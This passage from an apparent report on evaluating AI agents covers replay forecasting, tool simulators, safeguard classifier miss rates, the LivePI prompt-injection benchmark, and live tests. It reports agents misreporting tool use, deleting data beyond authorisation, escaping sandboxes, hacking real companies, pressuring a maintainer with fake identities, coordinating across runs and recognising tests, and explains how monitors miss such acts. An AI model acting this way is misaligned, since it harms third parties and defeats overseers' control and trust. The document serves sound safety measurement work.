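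Williams and colleagues report that they revised their forecasts after the release of GPT-5.4 but before looking at the outcomes. After looking, they found two mistakes in their baselines. They had registered the previous rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simple forecast look worse than it was, and they had miscalculated the forecasts based on difficult prompts. With both mistakes corrected, replay still beat the forecasts based on difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

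### Rare and unknown behaviour

The audit in the third step is meant to find problems that don't fit any existing category. Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new kind of problem in the ChatGPT releases they studied. In this behaviour, called calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. This is weak evidence of what the audit can detect, because it is a single case and the behaviour was fairly common.

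Replay also needs a lot of traffic. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The bill-paying firm receives 2,000 messages a month, so even a behaviour as common as calculator hacking with GPT-5.4 would appear less than once a month on average.

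Evaluators without access to private logs can start from public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Tests with the public conversations correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

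### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real service, or because users send the new model different messages. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic once it was in use. Let r(5.4→5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes recorded with GPT-5.2, r(5.4→5.4) the rate when it answers prefixes from its own conversations, and r(5.4) the rate in real use. Then

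r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the total forecast error. In the first bracket only the prefixes change, so it measures prefix fidelity. In the second, the model and the source of the prefixes stay the same and only the environment changes, so it measures environment fidelity. The two errors can offset each other. If the old prefixes double the rate and the replay environment then divides it by four, the forecast is half the true rate.

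The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, with 1.7 cases per 100,000 predicted and 35.2 observed, a 21-fold error. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator case. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service. They have since changed this.

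A developer can measure the environment error before a release by replaying the current model on its own traffic and comparing the result with the logs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check with GPT-5.5, in which the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT. OpenAI then forecast changes with GPT-5.6 Sol by comparing replays of the two models, rather than a replay with real traffic. If the environment halves the rates of both models, the ratio between them is still correct. This comparison fails when the environment affects the new model differently, for instance because that model uses a badly imitated tool more often.

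The prefix error is harder to check in advance, because it depends on conversations that have not happened yet. Rates often varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next, so the researchers suggest using the most recent records. But even the newest records show how people used the old model. If the firm's new assistant is more capable, the bookkeeper may write "deal with the mail" instead of "pay the Miller invoice". Ma and colleagues found that prompt injection succeeds more often when requests are more open-ended, so replaying the old requests would probably understate the risk.

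### Replaying an agent's tool calls

One regenerated reply is often enough to test a chatbot, but an agent's next turn can include hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on the state of files, websites and other services. Testers can rarely restore all of that state, and connecting an unreleased agent to the live systems would risk causing the harm they are trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model, GPT-5.4, write the tools' replies, as in ToolEmu. They tested this on about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the coding agent Codex. The simulator could use four aids:

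- The original record. If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same reply, including errors such as a lost connection.
- The code as it was at the time, in a container. The simulator can run commands there and return the real output when they do not need a network or other outside systems.
- A searchable database of calls and replies from other conversations, which shows what a tool's output normally looks like.
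- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a request would have returned.

This approach mixes several kinds of testbed, since some replies come from real software and others from a language model. For the bill-paying assistant, the aids would be the bank's recorded replies, a copy of the accounts from that morning, a collection of other bank replies, and read-only access to the bank's records.

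To measure realism, the researchers gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the beginning of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of comparisons without the four aids and in 49.5% with all of them, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

### Why a convincing run can give the wrong rate

A simulator can pass this test and still get the rates of misbehaviour wrong. Suppose it reproduced everything perfectly except calculator hacking, which occurred in 1.7 runs per 100,000 instead of 35.2, a rate 21 times too low. In nearly every pair, neither ending would contain the behaviour, so even a perfect judge would have to guess. Over all comparisons, the judge would mistake the simulated ending for the real one 49.98% of the time.

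The result also depends on the judge. A 50% score may mean that the two endings are alike or that the judge misses the differences between them. OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge replays of the same model, and the simulated run won 42% of the time. The agents and tasks had also changed, so the stronger judge may not explain the whole difference. The original record is most useful when the new agent acts as the old one did. A new kind of misbehaviour is likely to depart from that record, which leaves the simulator with less information to work from.

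Directly comparing rates in replay with rates in real use is better evidence. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, and the rates of misaligned behaviour were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, replay predicted more actions at severity level 3, which covers acts such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's real use of the model. It could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software too much.

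OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. This result supports a comparison between the two models, but it does not measure how many harmful actions a safeguard would have stopped.

### Testing a safeguard in the shadows

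The firm can also use replay to test a safeguard. It runs the new payment check on last year's payments and records which ones the check would have held. In shadow testing, the firm runs the check on current payments as they come in and records whether it would release or hold each one, but the existing procedure still determines what happens.

Both methods measure false alarms well, because nearly all real payments are legitimate. If the check would have held 60 of 3,000 payments, its false alarm rate is close to 2%, and a few undiscovered frauds would hardly change that. Shadow testing has the advantage of using the firm's records as they are at that moment, whereas testers running a replay have to restore the records to their earlier state. If they compare January's payments with the supplier list from March, the list may contain account numbers that the bookkeeper added later, and the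 check would then raise fewer false alarms than it would have in January.

Anthropic has published rates of this kind for its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent originally asked the user before running a command, and users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a classifier, itself a language model, decides instead. Simple actions, such as reading a file, skip the classifier. For other actions, it sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output, since either could mislead it. It first decides quickly whether to allow the action, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again with step-by-step reasoning.

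| Test set | Size | Rate measured | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real "overeager" actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Generated attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and it started to delete the copies on the shared server.

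The false alarm rate is the most precise of these figures, since chance alone would change it by only about 0.1 percentage points. If the 10,000 calls Anthropic counted include some that skip the classifier, the rate among the calls it classified is higher. If false alarms are independent, an agent that makes 100 such calls over a long task has a 33% chance of at least one.

The 17% miss rate is much less certain because it comes from only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed nine. The 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Traffic from many employees yielded so few cases because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice. Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards. The sample therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, and if these are also harder for the classifier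 to recognise, the true miss rate is higher.

The gap between 17% and 5.7% does not measure the abstraction error of generated cases, because the two sets contain different kinds of harm. But the misses suggest that generated cases can lack ambiguity about what the user has authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history, but it could be mistaken for permission. There is much less room for that mistake when an agent tries to send passwords to an unknown server.

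### After the first block

Recorded traffic contains only what happened after the old safeguard made its decision. If the new one decides differently, the rest of the record no longer applies. Suppose the new payment check would have held an invoice that the firm actually paid. The next message in the log is the supplier's thanks, so we can't tell from the log what the assistant would have done after a hold. It might have asked the bookkeeper, waited, or split the invoice into two smaller payments that the check would release.

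This matters for auto mode because a block does not end the task. The agent receives the classifier's refusal with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the software hands control to the user, or stops the agent if no user is present. Error rates for single actions therefore do not determine whether a false alarm leads to one extra attempt or ruins the task, or whether a correct block prevents the harm or only delays it until the agent finds a command that the classifier misses.

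A tester can rely on the replay until the first decision in each run that differs from the recording. After that, the agent needs tools that respond to its actions, either in an emulated environment or through a simulator like OpenAI's. The simulator mainly needs to be realistic about what happens after a refusal, but runs recorded without the safeguard contain no examples of that.

### Attacks that are not in the record

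Four hostile messages in a month are too few to measure a miss rate, and thieves chose those attacks when the old setup was in place. Testers can insert more attacks into real records, which keeps the surrounding material realistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted generated attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

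Over both groups of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these are not the miss rates on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. The comparison between the versions is more useful than either rate, although the combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier.

Inserted cases also let evaluators compare two safeguards on the same action. In another study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers may have been less careful than developers whose own projects were at risk.

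Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. If their refusals had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. In the formula for two layers, this shortfall corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. Even with a correlation this small, a human approver behind the classifier would have caught only 5% of what got through, not the 13.6% expected under independence.

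Constructed cases can give very different rates from recorded traffic if they concentrate on a known weakness. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with 128 scenarios about routine jobs such as deleting branches and restarting services. The scenarios varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 harmful actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). Some of the harmful actions never reached the classifier, but it missed 70% of those that did. Anthropic's own examples show the classifier going wrong on vague requests, which are far more common in these scenarios than in ordinary traffic. The 81% therefore does not predict how often auto mode fails in use. To estimate that, a developer would also need to know how often users make vague requests, which recorded traffic can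 show.

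## Live deployment

In a live test, the agent uses real services, so its payments move money and its emails reach people. The firm with the bill-paying assistant could run such a test in three ways.

The firm could open a test mailbox and a test bank account, deposit a small sum, and have its own staff play the suppliers and the thief. The assistant would then have to deal with the mail provider's actual spam filter and the bank's actual limits and delays, but the firm would still write every invoice and every attack.

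A company could run a pilot in which a few employees agree to use the assistant for their own work. Their requests are as vague as in ordinary use and, unlike the people in recorded traffic, they can respond to what the assistant does. However, the suppliers who receive the assistant's emails have not consented to the test.

The firm could instead release the assistant and monitor it in production. The users and thieves would then be real, but nobody would tell the firm which messages were attacks.

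### A working agent with test accounts

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested prompt injection against the OpenClaw agent, using test accounts. They installed it on a virtual machine and gave it a browser, a Gmail mailbox, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram accounts, and a wallet with a limited amount of real cryptocurrency. They invented the confidential files that attackers would try to steal.

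Each test case combines one of seven channels, one of 12 attack styles and one of five goals. The goals are to make the agent email out wallet details, switch off the firewall and security updates, run the attacker's program, forward a summary of the inbox, or send cryptocurrency. Many of the 420 possible combinations are not feasible, so the researchers ran 169.

An attack counted as successful if the hostile text influenced the run and the attacker's goal was achieved. GPT-5.3 judged each run. When the goal had a concrete effect, the researchers also checked evidence such as sent emails, transaction records and security settings. The table shows attack success without an added safeguard.

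| Model | Group chats (15 cases) | Email (50 cases) | Files on the machine (50 cases) | Links to code repositories (4 cases) | Public notes on GitHub Gist (50 cases) | All 169 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |
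| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |

Every group-chat attack worked on every model. Zhao and colleagues traced this to OpenClaw's code, which passes group members' messages to the model under the same label as the user's requests but labels tool output separately. The model may therefore treat a stranger in the group as its user. The attacks worked even from an account that could not message the agent directly.

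A simulation could easily have missed this fault. A tester's imitation chat program might have returned group messages as tool output, in which case the models would probably have resisted more of the attacks. But an emulation that connected OpenClaw's code to a dummy chat server should have revealed it.

The totals depend heavily on the number of cases per channel. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chats. If the five channels in the table counted equally, Claude's total would be about 30% and Gemini's would be 52%. For a firm that uses neither group chats nor code repositories, only the other channels matter, and there 1 of 150 attacks succeeded against Claude (0.7%) and 31 of 150 against Gemini (20.7%). The choice of model matters much more to this firm than the totals suggest.

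The results for repository links are imprecise because there were only four attempts. All four succeeded, which gives a 95% interval for the success rate of about 40% to 100%. Zhao and colleagues treat these cases as a warning of severe failures rather than an estimate of how common such failures are. They also list repeated runs and confidence intervals among the improvements their study needs.

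The test uses live accounts, but parts of it are still artificial. In the file and Gist cases, a harmless request leads the agent to the hostile text, so the reach term is again close to one. Most of the attacks also come from ten reusable templates, which the researchers did not adapt to each model.

### A safeguard written for the benchmark

Zhao and colleagues then tested a two-layer safeguard, using only GPT-5.3-Codex. The first layer searches incoming text for suspicious patterns, such as a request to ignore earlier instructions, and passes its findings to the second. Before each tool call runs, the second layer applies fixed rules to the tool, its arguments and those findings, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The researchers added seven rules for this environment, for example to protect the wallet's recovery details.

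The safeguard reduced attack success from 27.2% to zero. Since 46 attacks had succeeded without it, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 6.5% on its miss rate for attacks like these. Zhao and colleagues tailored the safeguard's rules to the attacks in their benchmark, so they warn against extending the result to other attacks.

Held calls also count as stopped attacks in the zero result, although a reviewer could still approve them. In the Anthropic study of permission requests, testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If the safeguard had held half of the 46 attacks and blocked the rest, and reviewers had refused the held calls at that same rate, about 20 attacks would have gone through, for an attack success rate of 12%.

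To measure false alarms, the researchers ran 123 ordinary tasks based on PinchBench, a benchmark for OpenClaw. The agent made 899 tool calls. The safeguard held eight for review and blocked one, so it interrupted 1.00% of them. The attacks tested the safeguard where its custom rules were most detailed, but those rules did not cover many of the tools used in the ordinary tasks. Both choices favour the safeguard. The bill-paying firm would need strict rules for payments, which are also its assistant's main job, so it should expect more interruptions.

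### From interrupted calls to interrupted tasks

A rate of 1% per call may sound low, but a long task has many calls. If each call has a chance f of being interrupted, independently of the others, the share of n-call tasks with at least one interruption is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The formula gives 63% for f = 1% and n = 100, but only about 7% for the PinchBench tasks, which averaged 7.3 calls. The data are consistent with this, since nine interruptions can affect at most nine of the 123 tasks, or about 7%.

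Nine interruptions are also too few for a precise forecast. The 95% interval for f runs from about 0.5% to 1.9%, so between 37% and 85% of 100-call tasks would have at least one interruption.

The assumption of independence also matters. Suppose only one task in five uses sensitive tools, and the safeguard interrupts 5% of the calls in those tasks and none in the others. The average is still 1% per call, but only about 20% of 100-call tasks are interrupted, an average of five times each. A developer should report interruptions per task as well as per call. The delay from each interruption also depends on whether anyone is there to respond. A bookkeeper at her desk can release a held payment in seconds, but a task she left running overnight may wait until morning.

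### What real participants add

In LivePI, the researchers wrote both the users' requests and the attacks. In the live laboratory of *Agents of Chaos*, real people instructed agents that had email, persistent memory and a command line. It was unclear whose instructions counted, a problem that a script with a single user cannot reveal.

The group-chat attacks in LivePI exploited the same uncertainty. At the bill-paying firm, a sales manager might ask the assistant to pay a friendly supplier early, or a supplier might join an internal email thread and write as if they worked for the firm. Before the firm can measure how often its safeguards miss such requests, it has to decide who may give the assistant which instructions. A laboratory with real participants is good for finding these gaps in the rules, but less useful for estimating how often they matter elsewhere, because that depends on who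 takes part and what they try.

Developers can also give real users access gradually. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before giving its staff wider access to Mythos Preview as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, when Anthropic monitored internal use. The long, networked runs that worried the company were hard to test in a short time. The institute concludes that control should rest mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation, although it still considers pre-deployment tests necessary.

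The size of a stage limits what the developer can learn from it. If a harmful action happens once in 10,000 tasks, the developer needs about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 200 employees each give the agent ten tasks a day, this takes 15 working days. Reaching the same chance for an action that happens once in a million tasks would take about six years. A short pilot can therefore support a decision to admit more users, but not a claim that severe failures are very rare.

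### What live results miss

Even in production, the firm sees only some of its safeguards' failures. Suppose the payment check stops eight frauds in a year, and the firm later learns of two that the check missed. The miss rate seems to be 20%. If the firm has discovered only half of the missed frauds, the check missed four and the true rate is 33%.

The firm can look for the other frauds by checking a random sample of released payments. But if four of 3,000 released payments are fraudulent, a sample of 300 has only a 34% chance of including any of them. Checking the most suspicious payments would find more frauds for the same effort, but would again miss those that do not look suspicious. The firm can combine the two methods, as long as it records each payment's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

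Attacks are also rare. The firm receives four hostile messages a month, or 48 a year. If its text filter misses 12 of them and the firm finds out about all 12, the 95% interval for the miss rate still runs from about 14% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new filter has halved the miss rate from 25%, the firm needs about 150 hostile messages with each filter, which would take about three years per filter.

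If a firm tests two filters one after the other, then by the second test the mail provider will have changed its spam filter, the firm will have replaced the model, and thieves will have new methods. If fewer attacks succeed, the firm cannot tell which change was responsible. To compare the two filters fairly, it can run both in the same period and randomly assign each message to one of them. This removes differences between periods but leaves each filter with about half the messages.

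Testers cannot repeat a live attack under exactly the same conditions, because web pages change and a supplier who has received one strange email may be suspicious of the next. They can still save the model version, the settings and every reply, which allows a partial replay.

The choice of users can bias a pilot in either direction. Enthusiasts may give the assistant more open-ended requests, which makes prompt injection more likely to succeed, but they may also know more about its weaknesses and read its requests for approval more carefully. Similarly, Anthropic measured auto mode's 0.4% false alarm rate on the work of its own employees, and customers may use different tools or phrase their requests differently.

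A monitoring system can get worse without any change to its own code. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Monitors often use an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. If a new model's reasoning reveals less about what it will do, the monitor may raise fewer alarms even though the agent behaves no better. A developer who replaces the model therefore has to measure the monitor's miss rate again.

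### Agents that broke out

Live tests can also harm people who are not involved in them. In 2026, several cybersecurity evaluations reached real systems outside their intended scope. These incidents show what can go wrong when a tester relies on an isolated environment. They do not show how often the usual safeguards against hacking fail, because the evaluators had turned those safeguards off to measure what the models could do.

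Agents at OpenAI broke through the isolation between separate runs and between the test environment and the internet. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) reconstructs the incident mainly from reports by OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents used a shared internal service to leave messages for agents in other runs and to reach the internet. Between 10 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

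By late May, an OpenAI team had already noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. In late June, monitoring detected suspicious network activity, but OpenAI did not stop the evaluation. After the agents caused an outage, OpenAI removed the compromised service, revoked credentials and later resumed its cyber evaluations. In the rebuilt service, the agents created a new message board. On 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents.

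Raftari argues that evaluators must verify a boundary while the agent is running, because a check beforehand cannot rule out that the agent will find a way through later. Before relying on containers, evaluators can also measure how well agents break out of them, and AISI released a benchmark for this in March 2026.

The shared messages also make it wrong to treat runs as independent, as evaluators usually do. Once agents can pass methods and credentials to each other, one success makes others more likely, so a thousand connected runs may contain much less information than a thousand separate ones.

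### Open connections that nobody intended

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in evaluations built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to break through anything to get online. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

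The incidents involved four models:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, but stopped when it recognised that they were real.
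- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic found the first three by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a group of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January. It then screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other case of similar or greater severity.

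The three incidents from the original search occurred in six runs, about one in every 23,500 transcripts. Anthropic selected transcripts in which internet access was possible, whether or not Claude had used it, so this rate does not estimate how often Claude would attack outsiders if it had the chance. The rate also does not apply to ordinary use, where safeguards are in place and people rarely ask Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

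Anthropic also tested which safeguards would have stopped the three incidents. Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and the auto mode classifier would have blocked two. New monitors that review an agent's reasoning after the fact would have caught two. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify its environment as simulated. The agent had used the same false conclusion to justify its actions, so the miss is an example of correlated errors. The auto mode classifier avoids this problem because it does not see the agent's explanations. Three incidents are too few to estimate a miss rate.

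Google had a similar incident in May 2026, during an evaluation run by the company Irregular. Its Gemini model gained access to systems at three real organisations through an unintended internet connection. In one case, a fictional target had the same name as a real company, as in the Opus 4.7 incident. Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases, but it had already gained access. Raftari bases this account on press reports and company statements, and treats the detailed cause as provisional.

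### Internet access on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in a cybersecurity challenge. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI wanted to test them under the conditions of a capable human attacker, who can download tools. It ran the challenge 122 times, with seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

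Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident, but it warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

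These runs were not fully independent either. One agent publicly posted instructions for using its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. A confidence interval that treats the 43 runs as independent would therefore make the 21% look more precise than it is.

The agents went beyond the intended scope of the task, but none broke out of AISI's sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems. No technical control enforced that scope. The agents could contact people outside the test, and AISI had not told them to leave those people alone. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge while staying within scope. This cannot be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions.

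On 21 July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and says it did not reconsider that risk quickly enough as models became more capable.

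The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Moonshot AI as companies that disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents in 2026.

### What the evaluators changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute announced that it had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most of its evaluation work:

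- It controls internet access more tightly. Under the plan in its incident report, evaluators have to justify access instead of granting it by default. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.
- It monitors evaluations as they run. AISI had promised a system that could flag or block actions outside the scope of the test.
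- It has reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. The plan included checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

These changes also affect what AISI can measure. An agent that cannot download tools is weaker than an attacker who can, so the test may understate what the model could do. AISI can reduce this error by placing the necessary tools inside the test environment. Monitoring also affects measurement, because a run that the monitor stops has no final result. Counting stopped runs as failures would understate the agent's ability, and excluding them could remove some of the most aggressive runs, so evaluators should report them separately.

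Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. Raftari lists its later changes, including stronger isolation for high-risk tests, checks before an evaluation begins, explicit instructions about scope, and classifiers that can block a tool call, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic has also set requirements for partners who run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and it now tests models on a misconfigured challenge that has no solution within its scope. METR is independently investigating the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff.

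Each measure addresses a different cause. Trying to open an outside connection from the test machine before the run would probably have revealed Anthropic's misconfiguration. This check would not have helped AISI, which wanted the connection open, or stopped OpenAI's agents, which later found a way through an existing barrier. Clear instructions about scope might have prevented some actions, but they cannot replace technical limits. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

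The bill-paying firm can apply this principle when it tests its payment check live. As in LivePI, it can limit the balance in the test account, which caps its loss if both the assistant and the check fail. A balance limit does not protect a stranger who receives a misleading email, so the firm should also restrict the test mailbox to addresses it owns. It can enforce both limits outside the assistant, where a hostile message cannot change them. The tester can then count an attempt to exceed a limit as a safeguard failure without letting it cause harm.

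Configuration errors can distort a test even when no outsider is at risk. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, an imitation company network with strong defenses. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. But a misconfigured router made the task easier than AISI had intended by letting the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the outer machines. The range also had no security team to respond to the attack, which probably raised the success rate further. AISI could measure the effect of the router error by correcting it and rerunning the same models.

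## Agents that recognise a test

A testbed without configuration errors can still give the wrong rates if the agent works out that it is in a test. Even if the mail server, accounting package and bank all respond as they would in real use, the assistant may handle payments more carefully because it thinks someone is grading it, or less carefully because it thinks no money will move.

Errors caused by evaluation awareness, an agent's belief (correct or not) that it is in a test, are harder to find than faults in the tools. If a simulated bank accepts a payment that the real one would refuse, the tester can find the fault by comparing the two banks. Evaluation awareness can depend on details that have nothing to do with the task. For example, naming a supplier "Test Supplier 7" may change whether the agent orders a payment, even though the name has no effect on whether the payment goes through.

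### Telling, saying and acting

Researchers can ask a model whether a run comes from a test, which shows what it can recognise. They can search an agent's written reasoning for remarks about a test, which shows what it considers unprompted. They can also vary how real the situation seems and check whether the agent acts differently. Only this third method shows whether awareness of the test distorts the results, because an agent may recognise a test and still behave as it always does.

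A simple formula connects the three. Let a be the share of test runs that the agent takes for tests, and b the share of real runs that it wrongly takes for tests. Let h_T be its rate of harmful actions when it thinks it is in a test, and h_R its rate when it does not. If nothing else differs between testbed and deployment, then

error = [a·h_T + (1 − a)·h_R] − [b·h_T + (1 − b)·h_R] = (a − b)(h_T − h_R)

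The error is zero if the agent is as likely to believe it is being tested during real work as during a test, or if that belief does not change its behaviour.

### What gives a test away

Williams and colleagues, who used replay to forecast misbehaviour, also measured how recognisable different testbeds are. They collected GPT-5.2 runs from real ChatGPT conversations, replays of such conversations and traditional tests. The traditional tests were alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour such as scheming or cheating on a task, and benchmarks in programming, mathematics and question answering.

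A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete run and classified it as a test or real traffic. Two monitors examined the reasoning of the copy that had produced the run. One looked for statements that the copy was in an alignment test, and the other looked for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how it is being overseen.

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the run as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
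| Agent states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Agent reasons about its oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

On all three measures, the rates for replayed and real conversations differed by at most a factor of 2.6. The detector therefore classified somewhere between 2% and 14% of the replays as tests.

The detector relied mainly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Its mistakes on real conversations fit this explanation, since most involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

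The detector's 99% probably overstates how often an agent recognises a test while it is working. The detector saw the whole run, including the end, and the researchers had asked it whether the run was a test. Stated awareness is probably an underestimate, because models do not write down everything that influences them.

The formula's result depends heavily on the choice of measure. Suppose the bill-paying assistant orders a fraudulent payment in 20% of attacks when it thinks they are real and in 2% when it thinks it is in a test. With the detector's rates for a and b, the test understates the assistant's rate of fraudulent payments by about 17 percentage points. With the highest rate of stated awareness, the error is about five points. For replay, the error is about 1.5 points even if the detector's rate is 14%.

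An agent on an isolated machine can also examine the machine. In an experiment described in AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (April 2026), researchers told the OpenClaw agent to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. They blocked outside network access but allowed internal connections to language models.

The agent identified AISI by name and inferred an employee's full name from a username in the network settings. It worked out which cloud provider and hardware AISI was using. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand models AISI had fine-tuned, which let the agent reconstruct a timeline of the institute's research. It also concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, based on what it knew of AISI's work and its own deployment. AISI hid more details after each round, but the agent repeatedly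 found other ways to recover the same information.

The experiment shows what an agent can discover when told to look. An agent processing invoices may never inspect its network settings, although it might while trying to repair a failed connection. AISI did not measure whether the discovery changed the agent's behaviour.

### Explaining the evidence away

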